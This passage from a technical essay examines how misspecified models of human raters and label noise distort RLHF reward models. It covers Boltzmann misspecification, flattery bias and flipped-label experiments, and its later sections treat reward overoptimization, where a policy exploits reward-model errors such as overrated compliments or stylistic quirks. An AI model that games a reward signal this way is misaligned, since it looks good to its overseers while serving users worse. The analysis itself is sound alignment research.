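No real rater fits the Boltzmann model exactly, so its users need to know which departures matter. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this question for inverse reinforcement learning, in which a program infers someone's reward function from their behavior. Assuming unlimited data, they ask whether the inferred reward has the same optimal policies as the true one and, by a stricter standard, whether it ranks all policies in the same order.

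The Boltzmann model provably meets the weaker standard if and only if, in every situation, the person is more likely to take the best action than any inferior one and takes every action at least occasionally. It meets the stricter standard only if the person is Boltzmann-rational, though possibly with a different β. A model that assumes error-free choice tolerates no departures.

As in the digit experiments, the model learns the right order only if the right choice is the most common one. In the flattery example, raters choose the worse answer 62% of the time. If the compliment were worth 0.4 instead of 1.0, they would choose it 48% of the time, and the model would get the order right but estimate the gap as 0.1 instead of 0.5. A bonus of 0.4 would still reverse every comparison in which the flattering answer is worse by less than 0.4, and a policy under training can produce many such comparisons.

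Skalse and Abate also find that nearly every plausible model of behavior fails if its discount rate is wrong. The discount rate is how much less a person values later rewards than immediate ones. They were surprised by this because researchers often pick the rate somewhat arbitrarily. The finding could matter for chat assistants. A student might prefer a tutor that finishes his homework to one that teaches him to do it. If we modeled him as giving full weight to next month's exam, we would wrongly infer that he doesn't care about learning. But the theorem requires the inferred reward to have exactly the right optimal policies. Skalse and Abate expect a small error in the discount rate to do little damage, and they leave that case to later work.

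Hong and Bhatia (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, measure the size of the error in the inferred reward instead of requiring an exact match. They show that a small, adversarially chosen bias in behavior can make this error arbitrarily large. But under assumptions they consider reasonable, the error is at most proportional to the error in the model of the human. They support this with simulated and human data from control tasks.

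The Boltzmann formula shows how both results can hold. When raters are almost unanimous, tiny changes in their choices imply large changes in the inferred reward gap. With β = 1, a 99.9% share for one option implies a gap of 6.9 and a 99.99% share implies a gap of 9.2, and the gap grows without limit as the share approaches 100%. Near an even split, an error of one percentage point in the share changes the inferred gap by only 0.04. A proportional bound helps only if the model of the rater is nearly right, and in the flattery example the model is wrong by 24 percentage points.

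### Adjusting the noise level

A developer might hope to account for raters' biases by modeling the raters as less rational, with a lower β. Ghosal, Zurek and colleagues (2022), in *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*, tested this in small grid worlds, where a simulated person demonstrated routes and a program inferred which colors of square the person valued. They estimated β by giving the person known rewards and measuring how well the person did. They then compared the program's inferences using this fitted β with those using the default of 1 and those of an "oracle" that knew the person's exact bias.

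The fitted β led to better results than the default for short-sighted people and for people who cared mainly about the most intense moment of an experience. It made no difference for people who were too optimistic about their chances. The fitted β often did much worse than the oracle, so knowing how much a person errs was not enough without also knowing what kind of errors they make.

Ghosal and colleagues also looked at why fitting sometimes failed. For extreme optimism, no reward function made the Boltzmann model match the behavior. For extreme short-sightedness, the model matched the behavior well, but about equally well under every reward they tried, so a good fit didn't guarantee that the program could recover the true reward.

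They found that overestimating β does more harm than underestimating it. Suppose a rater slips and picks a response that is 2 points worse under the true reward. With β = 1, the model gives this a 12% chance, so the slip barely counts against the true reward. With β = 5, the chance is about 1 in 22,000, so one slip nearly rules the true reward out. A low β keeps the program from concluding too much from any one choice, which is useful when it has only a handful to learn from.

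Hedging doesn't correct flattery, though. If 62% of raters choose a flattering answer over a better one, the inferred gap in its favor is 0.5/β. Changing β changes the size of that gap, but every positive β still ranks the flattering answer higher. A negative β would reverse the order, but it would also reverse every comparison that the raters got right.

Ghosal and colleagues also ran a user study in which seven people each gave five comparisons and five demonstrations for each of five reward functions. The demonstrations were deliberately made difficult to control. Fitting β helped with the demonstrations but made little difference to the comparisons, because people were nearly always right about which of two routes was better. This is mildly encouraging for RLHF, which relies on comparisons. But the participants had little opportunity to be misled when comparing routes on a small grid,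 and nobody designed the routes to appeal to them.

### Errors that repeat

The Boltzmann model treats a person's errors as independent from one choice to the next. *The Boltzmann Policy Distribution* (Laidlaw and Dragan, 2022) gives the example of a commuter who has three routes to work. Route B is the shortest, but she takes route A four days in a row. If we already know that she wants the shortest trip, the Boltzmann model treats those four days as four separate slips and still predicts route B for the fifth, whereas almost anyone would predict route A.

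An alternative model applies the Boltzmann formula to a person's whole policy, meaning their complete set of habits. It assumes that people are more likely to have good habits than bad ones, and that they keep the habits they have. Under this model, a commuter who has taken route A for four days probably has a habit of taking it.

Laidlaw and Dragan tested both models on recordings of people playing *Overcooked*, a game in which two players prepare soup together in a cramped kitchen. Both models took the goal of the game as given and predicted each player's next move. In all three kitchens, the standard Boltzmann model did no better than random guessing. The new model did nearly as well as one trained on many other people's games, although it learned about each player only from the game in progress, which lasted less than three minutes.

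They argue that if a model can't explain what people do when their goal is known, it can't infer the goal from what they do. The argument is strong for long sequences of moves but weaker for ratings, where the rater makes a single choice between two things in front of them. The experiment also didn't test whether either model could recover an unknown reward.

The new model should still reduce the damage from errors specific to one rater, but not from errors that raters share. If one rater picks the response with a numbered list a hundred times in a row, the standard model counts this as a hundred pieces of evidence that lists are better, while the new one can attribute it to that person's habit. But if a thousand raters all favor lists, the most likely explanation under the new model is that lists really are better, because the alternative is that a thousand people separately have the same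 habit.

### Modeling the bias itself

The remaining option is to write the bias into the model. Chan and colleagues studied how much this would help. Their simulated people planned ahead by adding up immediate and future rewards, and the researchers altered one step of that calculation at a time to produce different biases. Some overestimated their control over events, some were too optimistic, some felt losses more strongly than gains, and some ignored everything beyond the next few steps. A program then observed up to 30 of a person's actions and calculated the probability of each of 64 candidate rewards.

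When the program modeled the bias correctly, every type of bias except loss aversion had at least one setting that made the person more informative than a perfectly rational one. In a driving simulation, for example, a driver who planned seven steps ahead merged between two cars in much the same way under all four candidate rewards, so the program learned almost nothing about which reward was hers. A driver who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if she cared enough about speed, and otherwise merged. On average, watching her gave the program about as much information as narrowing the four candidates down to two.

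When the program wrongly modeled the person as Boltzmann-rational, its inferences were worse than the initial guess it had before observing any behavior. The harm from using the wrong model was much larger than the differences between biases. In one grid world, a short-sighted person walked to a nearby reward because she couldn't see a larger one farther away. The program treated her as having seen both and inferred that the distant one wasn't worth much more. Similarly, if a rater reads only the first paragraph of each response, a reward model could learn that errors farther down don't matter.

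Chan and colleagues also found that, in many cases, a model of the bias had to get only its type right, not its strength. Flattery works similarly. A developer who knows that compliments raise ratings can subtract an estimate of the effect from the inferred gap of +0.5, and any estimate above 0.5 ranks the plain answer higher. An estimate of 0.8 gives a gap of −0.3, which is too small in magnitude but has the right sign.

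In this sense, a known systematic error is easier to deal with than an unknown one. But Chan and colleagues chose the biases themselves and told the program which one it faced. They simulated people because nobody can observe a real person's reward function directly, and inferring it from behavior requires knowing the person's biases first. They also note that most of their results come from small artificial worlds.

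### Telling a bias from a preference

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) accepts that the Boltzmann model is useful but argues that AI researchers should look for alternatives. People respond to how a question is framed, anchor on the first number they hear, and misjudge very high and very low probabilities. None of these errors depends only on the reward gap. A developer could add each known bias to the model, but the model would still treat any bias that psychologists haven't yet described as a preference.

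A program could instead try to learn people's biases and preferences together. Chan and colleagues mention an earlier attempt by Shah and colleagues in which this brought very little benefit. There is also a difficulty of principle, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues take from work by Armstrong and Mindermann. Very different combinations of bias and preference can produce the same behavior, and preferring simpler explanations doesn't reliably pick out the sensible one. In the flattery example, at least three explanations predict that 62% of choices will go to the flattering answer:

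| Explanation | True reward of the flattering answer relative to the plain one | Effect of the compliment | β |
|---|---|---|---|
| The flattering answer is better | +0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Raters like compliments | −0.5 | +1.0 | 1 |
| Raters tend to choose what they like less | −0.5 | 0 | −1 |

The choices don't rule out the third explanation, which is absurd only because of what we already know about people. Afrin and Shihab reach a similar conclusion with a different argument, proving that ratings can't reveal a shared error.

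Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that the missing knowledge could come from "resource rationality", the view that many biases result from people making sensible use of limited time and attention. A program built on this assumption would give more weight to choices people made after longer thought, and would treat their preferences as what they would choose if better informed and more reflective. They say only that this approach may avoid the problem.

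The idea suggests an experiment in which some raters get thirty seconds and others get ten minutes with a textbook. If the preference for the flattering answer is weaker among raters with more time, much of it was probably error. But if the preference is just as strong after ten minutes, the experiment can't distinguish a persistent bias from part of what people want from an assistant.

Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also question whether a single number can represent what people value. Sometimes two options are good in such different ways that a person thinks neither is better but doesn't think they are equal either. A rater might feel this way about a blunt, complete answer and a gentle, partial one. If raters split evenly, the Boltzmann model gives both answers the same reward. One could test whether the rewards are equal by improving the blunt answer slightly, say by 0.2 in reward. If they were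 equal before the change, about 55% of raters should now prefer the blunt answer, whereas raters who couldn't compare the two might still split evenly. Detecting that difference would take at least 400 ratings of a single pair.

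## Random label errors and reward-model accuracy

Under the Boltzmann model, raters make more errors when two responses are close in quality. Most experiments on noisy labels use a cruder model. The experimenter reverses each label with the same probability ε, whether the responses differ trivially in wording or one contains a dangerous mistake. The experimenter then trains a reward model on the altered labels and measures how much accuracy it loses.

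### What uniform flips do

Suppose a share p of raters would choose response A over response B. After flipping, a label favors A if it favored A before and escaped the flip, or if it favored B and the flip reversed it:

observed share = (1 − ε)p + ε(1 − p) = ε + (1 − 2ε)p

Subtracting one half from both sides shows what happens to A's lead:

observed share − ½ = (1 − 2ε)(p − ½)

When ε is below one half, flipping moves every share closer to an even split, but the response that was ahead stays ahead. When ε is exactly one half, the labels carry no information.

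A developer who knows ε can recover p by subtracting ε from the observed share and dividing by 1 − 2ε, but the division also magnifies the sampling error. Because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of labels, the developer needs about 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many labels for the same precision.

| Flip rate ε | Observed share if the true share is 73% | 1/(1 − 2ε)² |
|---|---|---|
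| 0% | 73% | 1 |
| 10% | 68% | 1.6 |
| 25% | 62% | 4 |
| 30% | 59% | 6.3 |
| 40% | 55% | 25 |
| 49% | 50.5% | 2,500 |

The factor is exact when raters split evenly but too low when the split is lopsided. At ε = 0.25, estimating a true share of 90% takes about 9 times as many labels as it would without flips, and a share of 99% takes about 77 times as many, because flipped labels outnumber the few real dissenting votes that would otherwise make the estimate precise.

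Flips also distort the reward gaps that a developer infers. A low β shrinks all gaps in proportion, but flips shrink large gaps more than small ones. At ε = 0.25, a true gap of 1 looks like 0.47 and a gap of 3 looks like 0.98. No gap can look larger than 1.1, since at least a quarter of the labels will always favor the worse response. These figures assume that the reward model fits each pair separately. If a serious factual error lowers the reward by 3 points and a compliment raises it by 1, the error seems only about twice as important as the compliment. A developer can't undo the distortion just by loosening the KL penalty, because that rescales all gaps equally.

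This holds whatever the raters' reason for preferring A. In the earlier flattery example, 62% of raters chose the flattering answer over a better one. If a quarter of the labels are flipped, the share falls to 56%, which is still a majority. A developer who corrects for the flips brings the share back to 62% and so restores the raters' full bias toward flattery.

### From digits to preferences

The formula helps explain the digit experiments that Simplicia cited, which David Rolnick, Andreas Veit, Serge Belongie and Nir Shavit published in 2017. They kept every correct label and added random ones. If someone did the same to preference data, with a hundred random labels for each correct one, the right option would get 51 labels and the wrong one 50, a flip rate of 49.5%. Each label would be worth about a ten-thousandth of a clean one, but there would be 101 times as many, so the diluted dataset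 would be worth about 1% of the clean data inside it. A network could still learn the task if the original dataset was about a hundred times larger than necessary.

Flipping is harsher than dilution, because correct labels disappear and the dataset stays the same size. Shen, Sharma and Qin (2024), in *Towards Data-Centric RLHF*, tried it on four public preference datasets. HH-RLHF is Anthropic's collection of human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness, UltraFeedback contains judgments by a language model, LMSYS comes from a public site for comparing chatbots, and PKU-SafeRLHF concentrates on safety. They trained reward models of four kinds on each. With 30% of the labels flipped, the models kept the following shares of their peak accuracy:

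| Reward model | HH-RLHF | UltraFeedback | LMSYS | PKU-SafeRLHF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 350 million parameters | 88.6% | 95.0% | 94.9% | 92.6% |
| TinyLlama, 1 billion | 90.1% | 95.4% | 95.4% | 94.4% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 78.9% | 93.3% | 94.6% | 84.9% |
| Llama 2-Chat, 7 billion | 92.7% | 93.6% | 92.4% | 90.7% |

Shen and colleagues call all four datasets "extremely noise invariant" and report that performance holds until 30–40% of the labels are flipped. They don't give a separate threshold for each dataset.

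Percentages of peak accuracy understate the loss, because guessing alone gets half the pairs right. If a reward model peaks at 70% accuracy, guessing already reaches 71% of that peak. A model that keeps 95% of its peak has an accuracy of 66.5% and has lost about a sixth of its advantage over guessing. One that keeps 78.9% has an accuracy of 55% and has lost about three-quarters. "Noise invariant" fairly describes the results on UltraFeedback and LMSYS, but is generous for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 on HH-RLHF.

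The same experiments allow a rough check of the formula for how much extra data flipped labels require. With 30% of labels flipped, the formula calls for 6.25 times as much data, so the flips should do about as much harm as discarding 84% of the dataset. When Shen and colleagues trained on parts of the data, models needed only 10–25% of HH-RLHF to reach 95% of their full accuracy, but at least half of PKU-SafeRLHF. HH-RLHF should therefore have tolerated the flips better than PKU-SafeRLHF, but it did worse for three of the four models. One possible reason is that the formula describes an ideal estimator that averages over the flips, while a large network can also memorize them. If so, the formula gives only the minimum damage to expect.

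Accuracy changes little until the error rate is high because it measures only which response scores higher. Suppose a reward model effectively pools 100 labels about one kind of comparison, and 73% of them would favor the better response if there were no errors. With 30% of labels flipped at random, the majority still favors the better response about 97% of the time, even though the inferred gap in scores has shrunk from 1 to 0.37. With 40% flipped, the majority is right about 82% of the time, and with 45%, only 68%. So accuracy stays nearly flat and then drops steeply as errors increase. With more labels, the drop starts at a higher error rate.

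The reward models' confidence fell much sooner. As the flip rate rose, the probabilities they assigned to the preferred responses clustered around 50%, as the formula predicts. This happened fastest in models trained on HH-RLHF and LMSYS, and Shen and colleagues suspect that HH-RLHF had noisier labels to begin with. On UltraFeedback, flipping 30% of the labels even improved calibration, reducing the average mismatch between confidence and accuracy from 0.183 to 0.086. But a model that assigned 50% to every pair would have no mismatch, so better calibration here doesn't mean the model predicts preferences better.

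This loss of confidence is the closest the flipping experiments come to supporting the shield hypothesis, because smaller reward gaps change a policy less. But lower confidence shrinks both the bonus for a compliment and the penalty for a false answer, as a low β does.

### Shifted labels and random labels

A more recent result seems to show that reward models can withstand systematic error too. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, trained a reward model on HelpSteer2, a dataset in which people compare two responses on a seven-level scale. A label of +3 means that one particular response is much better, −3 that it is much worse, and 0 that the two are about equal. The researchers corrupted some of the labels, either by what they call "systematic shift" or by replacing them with random ones. They then scored the model on RewardBench, a standard test set for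 reward models:

| Share of labels corrupted | Accuracy, systematic shift | Accuracy, random replacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 84.3% | 84.3% |
| 25% | 82.8% | 80.4% |
| 50% | 82.9% | 75.7% |
| 75% | 80.8% | 72.2% |
| 100% | 84.6% | 53.2% |

Shifting every label in the dataset made no clear difference to accuracy. The dip at 75% is probably chance variation between training runs, since accuracy recovered at 100%. On a second benchmark, accuracy stayed between 64.7% and 67.3% at every amount of shift, compared with 65.4% for clean labels.

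The name "systematic shift" is misleading, though, because the error is random and mild. Each corrupted label moved one level up or down with equal probability, except that a label at the end of the scale stayed the same if the move would have taken it off the scale. A +1 became 0 or +2, so a narrow win could become a tie, and a tie could become a narrow win for either side, but the shift could never reverse a winner. It also averages to zero, apart from a slight pull inward at the ends.

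Random replacement is more destructive because it can reverse the winner. A label drawn at random from the seven levels favors the loser three times in seven. With 75% of the labels replaced, about 57% of the pairs with a true winner still have a label that favors it, 32% have one that favors the loser, and 11% are labeled as ties. Excluding ties, the flip rate is 36%, which is within the range where Shen and colleagues saw accuracy deteriorate, so the two papers agree well once their noise is in the same units.

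Afsharrad and colleagues say that their model's learned thresholds absorb systematic biases. A threshold is the reward gap at which raters switch from one label to the next, such as from "slightly better" to "better". Learned thresholds could plausibly absorb a habit of exaggerating, since they can shift if raters call every small difference a large one. But the same thresholds apply to every pair. In the noise experiments they were also symmetric around zero, so they couldn't have absorbed even a general preference for whichever response came first.

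An experiment could test the effect of bias by moving every label one level toward the answer that compliments the user. This couldn't reverse a clear winner either, but it would turn narrow losses for the complimentary answer into ties and ties into wins. Across thousands of pairs, the reward model would learn to score compliments higher. The published experiment didn't test this, so its result isn't evidence that reward models are robust to bias.

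### Errors that depend on the item

Raters make more errors on some comparisons than on others. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, contrast two cases. In the first, a user wants to reschedule something for 10 AM and one response changes the time to 2 PM, so almost every rater will pick the other response. In the second, one response offers practical help and the other offers sympathy, and reasonable people will differ over which is better. A uniform noise model gives both comparisons the same flip rate, so it doesn't capture this difference.

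If difficulty were the only thing that varied, the uniform model would merely be imprecise. It fails badly when errors lean in one direction. Suppose 62 out of 100 raters would choose a plain, correct answer over a flattering, wrong one if the compliment had no effect on them. Now suppose the compliment sways 24 of those 62 and drives nobody the other way. That makes 24% of all labels wrong:

| How the wrong labels arise | Wrong labels | Share choosing the plain answer |
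|---|---|---|
| No errors | 0% | 62% |
| Uniform flips | 24% | 56% |
| The compliment sways raters one way | 24% | 38% |

The same amount of error leaves the right answer ahead in one case and behind in the other. So a developer can't tell whether a dataset is safe to train on from its flip rate alone, even if that rate is accurate.

An average over the whole dataset is even less informative. If raters flip 5% of the labels on nine-tenths of the comparisons and 70% on the rest, the average flip rate is only 11.5%, even though most of the labels are wrong on a tenth of the comparisons. A developer who compared that average with the experiments on uniform flips might wrongly conclude that the noise is well below the level that does harm.

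### How researchers estimate the noise

Nobody can observe the true label of a human preference, so estimates of the noise in real datasets rely on a substitute for it. In *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) estimate that 39% of the labels in HH-RLHF are noisy. They ran Cleanlab, which looks for labels that conflict with a classifier's predictions, and it flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples. The same procedure flagged 48% of SHP, a dataset of preferences among Reddit replies, but only 4% of HelpSteer, 6% of UltraFeedback and 1% of PKU-SafeRLHF.

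No person rechecked those labels, so 39% is the rate at which a model disagreed with the raters. The pattern across datasets also suggests that some of the disagreement isn't error. HH-RLHF and SHP record which of two responses someone preferred, while for the other three datasets Pan and colleagues used scores for single responses. Their method judges responses one at a time. If the Cleanlab classifier did so too, it would often disagree with sound choices, because whether a rater prefers a mediocre answer depends on the answer it is paired with.

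An older estimate for HH-RLHF is much lower. In *Secrets of RLHF in Large Language Models Part II*, Wang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models on the same comparisons in different orders. For about 25% of the pairs, the models' average score was higher for the response the rater had rejected, even though the rater's choice was in their training data. A reward model trained only on the most suspect pairs performed below chance on a validation set, and reversing those pairs' labels improved its performance.

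Wang and colleagues also had GPT-4 label the validation set. GPT-4 agreed with the rater on only 16% of the 500 pairs where the reward models disagreed most strongly with the rater, compared with 96% of the 500 pairs where the reward models agreed most strongly. This is good evidence that the reward models' disagreements with the raters weren't just random error. It doesn't show that the raters were wrong, because GPT-4 was also trained on human ratings and may share the reward models' biases.

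These methods detect labels that disagree with other labels on similar responses. If most raters prefer a false answer because it contains a compliment, the reward models learn to favor the compliment, and the label that disagrees comes from the rater who noticed the answer was false. Removing suspect labels would then discard the correct label and keep the shared errors.

SelectiveRM, the method in the optimal-transport paper, removes labels in this way. Optimal transport matches one collection of points to another with the smallest total difference between matched points. SelectiveRM matches the dataset's responses and their labels to the same responses and the reward model's current predictions. Two points match poorly if their texts differ in meaning or if the label differs from the prediction. The program matches only part of the data, such as the best-matching 80% if it estimates 20%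 noise, and training ignores the rest. In tests with 20% of the labels flipped, this raised the share of variance in held-out labels that the model explained from 9% to 31% on HelpSteer and from 64% to 77% on PKU-SafeRLHF.

But those tests flipped labels at a fixed rate, whereas the method is meant to handle noise that varies between items. Pan and colleagues acknowledge that it may fail when noise resembles the systematic patterns in clean data. A bias that raters share would produce noise of this kind.

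CleanRM tries to solve this problem with outside information. It estimates two error rates for every response, the chance μ that a good response gets a bad label and the chance ν that a bad one gets a good label. The flip formula then becomes

observed share of good labels = ν + (1 − μ − ν) × true share

which reduces to the earlier version when μ and ν both equal ε. Pan and colleagues note that noisy labels alone generally can't determine rates that differ from item to item. They therefore set aside 5% of the training data with clean labels. An estimator guesses the error rates, corrects each noisy label accordingly, and adjusts its guesses until the corrected labels match the clean ones on similar responses.

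The correction replaces each label r, which is 1 for good and 0 for bad, with (r − ν)/(1 − μ − ν). With both error rates, μ and ν, at 0.25, a good label becomes 1.5 and a bad one becomes −0.5. The average over many labels is now right, but the two values are twice as far apart, so their variance is four times as large. The same factor of four appears in the formula for the amount of data needed.

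To test the method, Pan and colleagues simulated noise whose rate varied from one response to another. On HelpSteer, a reward model trained on the noisy labels did worse than one that predicted the average for every response. Correcting with a single global error rate let the model explain 10% of the variance, and correcting item by item raised this to 34%. The global correction also did worse than the item-by-item one on the other two datasets, so knowing the average error rate is much less useful than knowing the rate for each response.

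Whether CleanRM could correct a shared bias depends on who supplies the clean labels. The experiments used the dataset's original labels, from before the simulated corruption, and so treated any bias in HelpSteer's raters as correct. Pan and colleagues suggest expert audits or repeated annotation for real projects. An expert with a pharmacology textbook would catch the false claim about antibiotics, but repeated annotation by ordinary raters would converge on the flattering answer, and CleanRM would then adjust the remaining labels to match it.

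### What a fixed test set leaves out

Nearly all of this evidence consists of scores on fixed test sets, which count small and large errors the same. Afsharrad and colleagues also measured the size of the errors. On RewardBench, an ordinary Bradley-Terry reward model ranked 433 pairs wrongly, by an average of 3.8 points and in some cases by as many as 20. Their own model ranked 282 pairs wrongly, by an average of 0.5 points and never by more than about 2.5. Reward scales can differ between training methods, which may explain part of the difference. Still, an answer with 20 undeserved points matters far more in policy training than a dozen near ties, because the policy learns to write more answers like it.

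Test accuracy also barely reflects faults that appear rarely or never in the test set. Suppose a reward model badly overrates answers in an unusual format that appears in one test pair out of a thousand. Fixing the fault would raise accuracy by at most a tenth of a percentage point, but a policy that learns to use the format can use it in every answer. And if the test raters have the same weaknesses as the training raters, a reward model that has learned those weaknesses gets a higher test accuracy.

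Both papers on item-dependent noise also report training policies. When CleanRM supplied the reward, a model with 8 billion parameters gave safe responses to 79% of the adversarial prompts in one benchmark, compared with 67% when the reward model was trained on uncorrected labels. Noisy labels evidently made the policy less safe here, which counts somewhat against the shield hypothesis. But another language model judged the responses, and training lasted only 20 steps, which Pan and colleagues found was enough for alignment without causing overoptimization.

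## How random errors become fixed errors in a trained reward model

Developers fit a reward model to a single set of noisy labels, and the effects of that set's random errors stay in the model until someone retrains it. Noise can therefore do harm, although it looks harmless or even slightly protective by two other measures. Flipped labels lower the model's test accuracy slowly, and they shrink its reward for flattery along with its reward for accuracy.

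### Fresh errors and frozen errors

Suppose 16 answers to a question are equally good, and a rater scores each of them with a normally distributed random error. The top-scoring answer wins by luck alone, and on average its error is about 1.8 standard deviations. Among 1,000 answers, the winner's error averages about 3.2 standard deviations. (Both figures lie below the search bound from the section on averaging, which gives 2.4 and 3.7.)

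A second round of human ratings would correct the winner's inflated score, because the raters' new errors would be independent of their old ones and the expected error would be zero. But a reward model that overrates an answer by 3.2 standard deviations gives it the same score every time.

The difference matters most when a policy trains for thousands of steps. Suppose it produces much the same answer 100 times. If people rated the answer afresh each time, their errors would largely cancel, and the average error would have a standard deviation only a tenth as large as a single rating's. A reward model's error would push the policy in the same direction all 100 times. The raters' personal and occasional errors (b and e in the opening section) enter the reward model's error (m) through the training labels. They then recur whenever the same features do, so for the policy they are systematic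 errors.

Suppose there are a thousand harmless quirks of style, such as ending on a proverb, and each one separates two otherwise equal responses in 100 of the training comparisons. Raters don't care about any of them, so every label is a coin toss. Few quirks will be preferred in exactly 50 of their 100 comparisons, though, and the reward model's estimate of each quirk's value has a standard error of 0.2 points. Most of the estimates end up near zero, but by chance the highest of the thousand is about 3.2 standard errors above it, or 0.65 points.

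Flipping a quarter of the labels leaves the quirks' errors the same size, because labels that were coin tosses are still coin tosses after flipping. But it shrinks real differences. By the flip formula, a true gap of 1 point between a correct and an incorrect answer now looks like 0.47. As a result, a policy that would gain more reward from fixing its mistake under clean labels now gains more from adding the quirk that the reward model overrates most.

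A policy can also combine quirks. If the reward model simply adds their values, the ten quirks that random error raised most would together add about 5 points to an answer's score, but an answer containing all ten would be close to unreadable. This is one way that features that are harmless individually, and that no rater ever preferred, can damage quality.

### Overoptimization with perfectly consistent labels

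The historical baseline is an experiment with no label noise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human raters with a "gold" reward model of 6 billion parameters. It labeled 100,000 pairs of responses, always preferring the one it scored higher. They trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels. They then optimized responses against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

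The gold model both supplied the ratings and defined quality, so the ratings had no shared error. Even so, the gold score rose and then fell as optimization continued. A limited reward model trained on limited data is therefore enough to cause overoptimization, even when raters are neither noisy nor biased.

Gao and colleagues found that simple formulas described the curves. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. For best-of-n sampling,

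gold score = d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model and its data. The first part is the gain from optimization and the second is the loss from errors, so the gold score peaks at d = α/2β. The researchers settled on this formula using at most 1,000 candidates and then tested it with 60,000. For reinforcement learning the best fit was d(α − β log d), which bends over more slowly.

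More data raised the gold scores and reduced overoptimization. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models barely beat chance. Training on the same comparisons four times changed nothing, while training on four times as many comparisons helped substantially. This fits the idea that many of the errors depend on which comparisons happened to be in the dataset, since repeating the same comparisons can't correct for chance patterns in them.

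In these experiments, a KL penalty did not measurably improve the gold score at a given KL divergence. It only made the policy settle sooner, much like stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

They also worked out what random error should do to selection in the simplest case. Suppose a response's score is its quality plus an independent error, both are normally distributed, and both average zero. Then

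expected quality = score × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(error))

If quality and error have equal variance, a response that scores 4 has an expected quality of 2. If the error variance is three times the quality variance, the expected quality is 1. When error is independent and normally distributed, a high score therefore overstates expected quality, but a higher score always means higher expected quality. Since the gold score did decline, Gao and colleagues inferred that the errors broke one of these assumptions or that some other effect caused the decline.

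This is a problem for any simple claim that noisy labels cause overoptimization. Noisy labels could cause it only if the errors they leave in the reward model are extreme or related to quality.

### Noisy and consistent raters in AlpacaFarm

Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) give the most direct evidence that label noise causes overoptimization in *AlpacaFarm*. While building a cheap simulator of human feedback, they found that a version with very consistent raters gave misleading results.

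The researchers started with a 7-billion-parameter language model that had learned from examples to follow instructions, and collected comparisons of its answers from three sources. The first was a group of crowdworkers who had passed a qualification test. The second was a pool of 13 simulated raters, each a language model with its own prompt. The researchers flipped this pool's labels 25% of the time by replacing half of them with coin tosses, which also halved the cost of these labels. The third was GPT-4 with one fixed prompt and no randomness in its sampling.

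For each source, the researchers trained a reward model and optimized against it using best-of-n sampling, proximal policy optimization (PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm), and expert iteration, which trains a policy on its own best-of-n answers. They measured success by win rate, the share of prompts on which raters preferred the policy's answer to one from Davinci003, an older OpenAI model.

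With the crowdworkers and with the noisy pool, the win rate rose and then fell while the reward model's score went on rising. With GPT-4's labels the researchers saw no such fall. Yet GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with each other, 65% of the time compared with 66%. What set it apart was that it rarely contradicted itself. To measure this, Dubois and colleagues checked how often a single label disagreed with a majority of three others from the same source, a figure they call variance. They also asked people to judge the policies trained with PPO:

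| Source of training labels | Variance | Win rate fell with more optimization | Win rate as judged by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crowdworkers | 0.35 | Yes | 55% |
| Simulated pool with 25% flips | 0.43 | Yes | 43% |
| GPT-4, one prompt | 0.10 | No | 50% |
| None (the starting policy) | | | 44% |

Dubois and colleagues suggest that the crowdworkers' inconsistency contributed to overoptimization by producing a worse reward model. They tested this by varying the simulator. Without label flips, best-of-n sampling kept improving with both the single GPT-4 prompt and the pool of 13 raters. Adding flips accounted for most of the overoptimization, which seemed to appear even with the single prompt but was strongest when they combined flips with the varied pool.

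This test is better evidence than the original comparison, because people and GPT-4 differ in much more than consistency. GPT-4's labels from a single prompt may follow simple rules that a reward model can learn easily, and adding random flips doesn't change those rules.

It also shows that disagreement doesn't always lead to visible overoptimization. The pool without flips had a variance of 0.26, not far below the crowdworkers' 0.35, yet win rates kept improving with it. The researchers tried flip rates of 17.5%, 25% and 35%, and chose 25% because it was the lowest that made win rates fall. The simulator therefore resembles the crowdworkers partly by design, so we can't use it to determine how much of the crowdworkers' overoptimization came from noise.

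Another difficulty with the main comparison is that each source judged the policies trained on its own labels. People judged the first set, the simulated pool (without flips) the second, and GPT-4 the third. If the policy had learned to exploit GPT-4, GPT-4 would have recorded this as an improvement. The absence of overoptimization in that case means that the reward model predicted GPT-4's judgments well, but not that the answers were good.

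Human-judged win rates partly fill this gap. Training on GPT-4's labels raised the win rate from 44% to 50%, while training on the noisy pool's labels left it about the same. But variance doesn't predict the full ranking, since the policy trained on the crowdworkers' labels did best, at 55%, even though the crowdworkers were much less consistent than GPT-4.

One likely reason is that crowdworkers both supplied the labels and judged the results, so anything they liked for bad reasons helped the policy trained on their labels in both training and evaluation. For instance, they preferred longer answers, and PPO on human labels roughly doubled answer length. The training settings also differed, with a KL penalty coefficient ten times as large for this policy as for those trained on simulated labels, though the right value depends on the scale of the rewards.

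No one was checking facts. When asked who made Berlin, the starting policy answered that the German people did, while the policy trained on noisy simulated labels wrote a confident history that began with the "Tubal and Jabal tribes" in 2300 BC. Dubois and colleagues say it isn't clear that any of their training improved faithfulness or knowledge.

### Combining several reward models

If a reward model's fixed errors are partly due to chance, a developer might train several reward models and look for answers that all of them score highly. In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) tested this by repeating Gao and colleagues' design with smaller, open models. Their gold standard was a 7-billion-parameter reward model trained on AlpacaFarm's human preferences. They ran the experiment with clean labels and again with 25% of the labels wrong.

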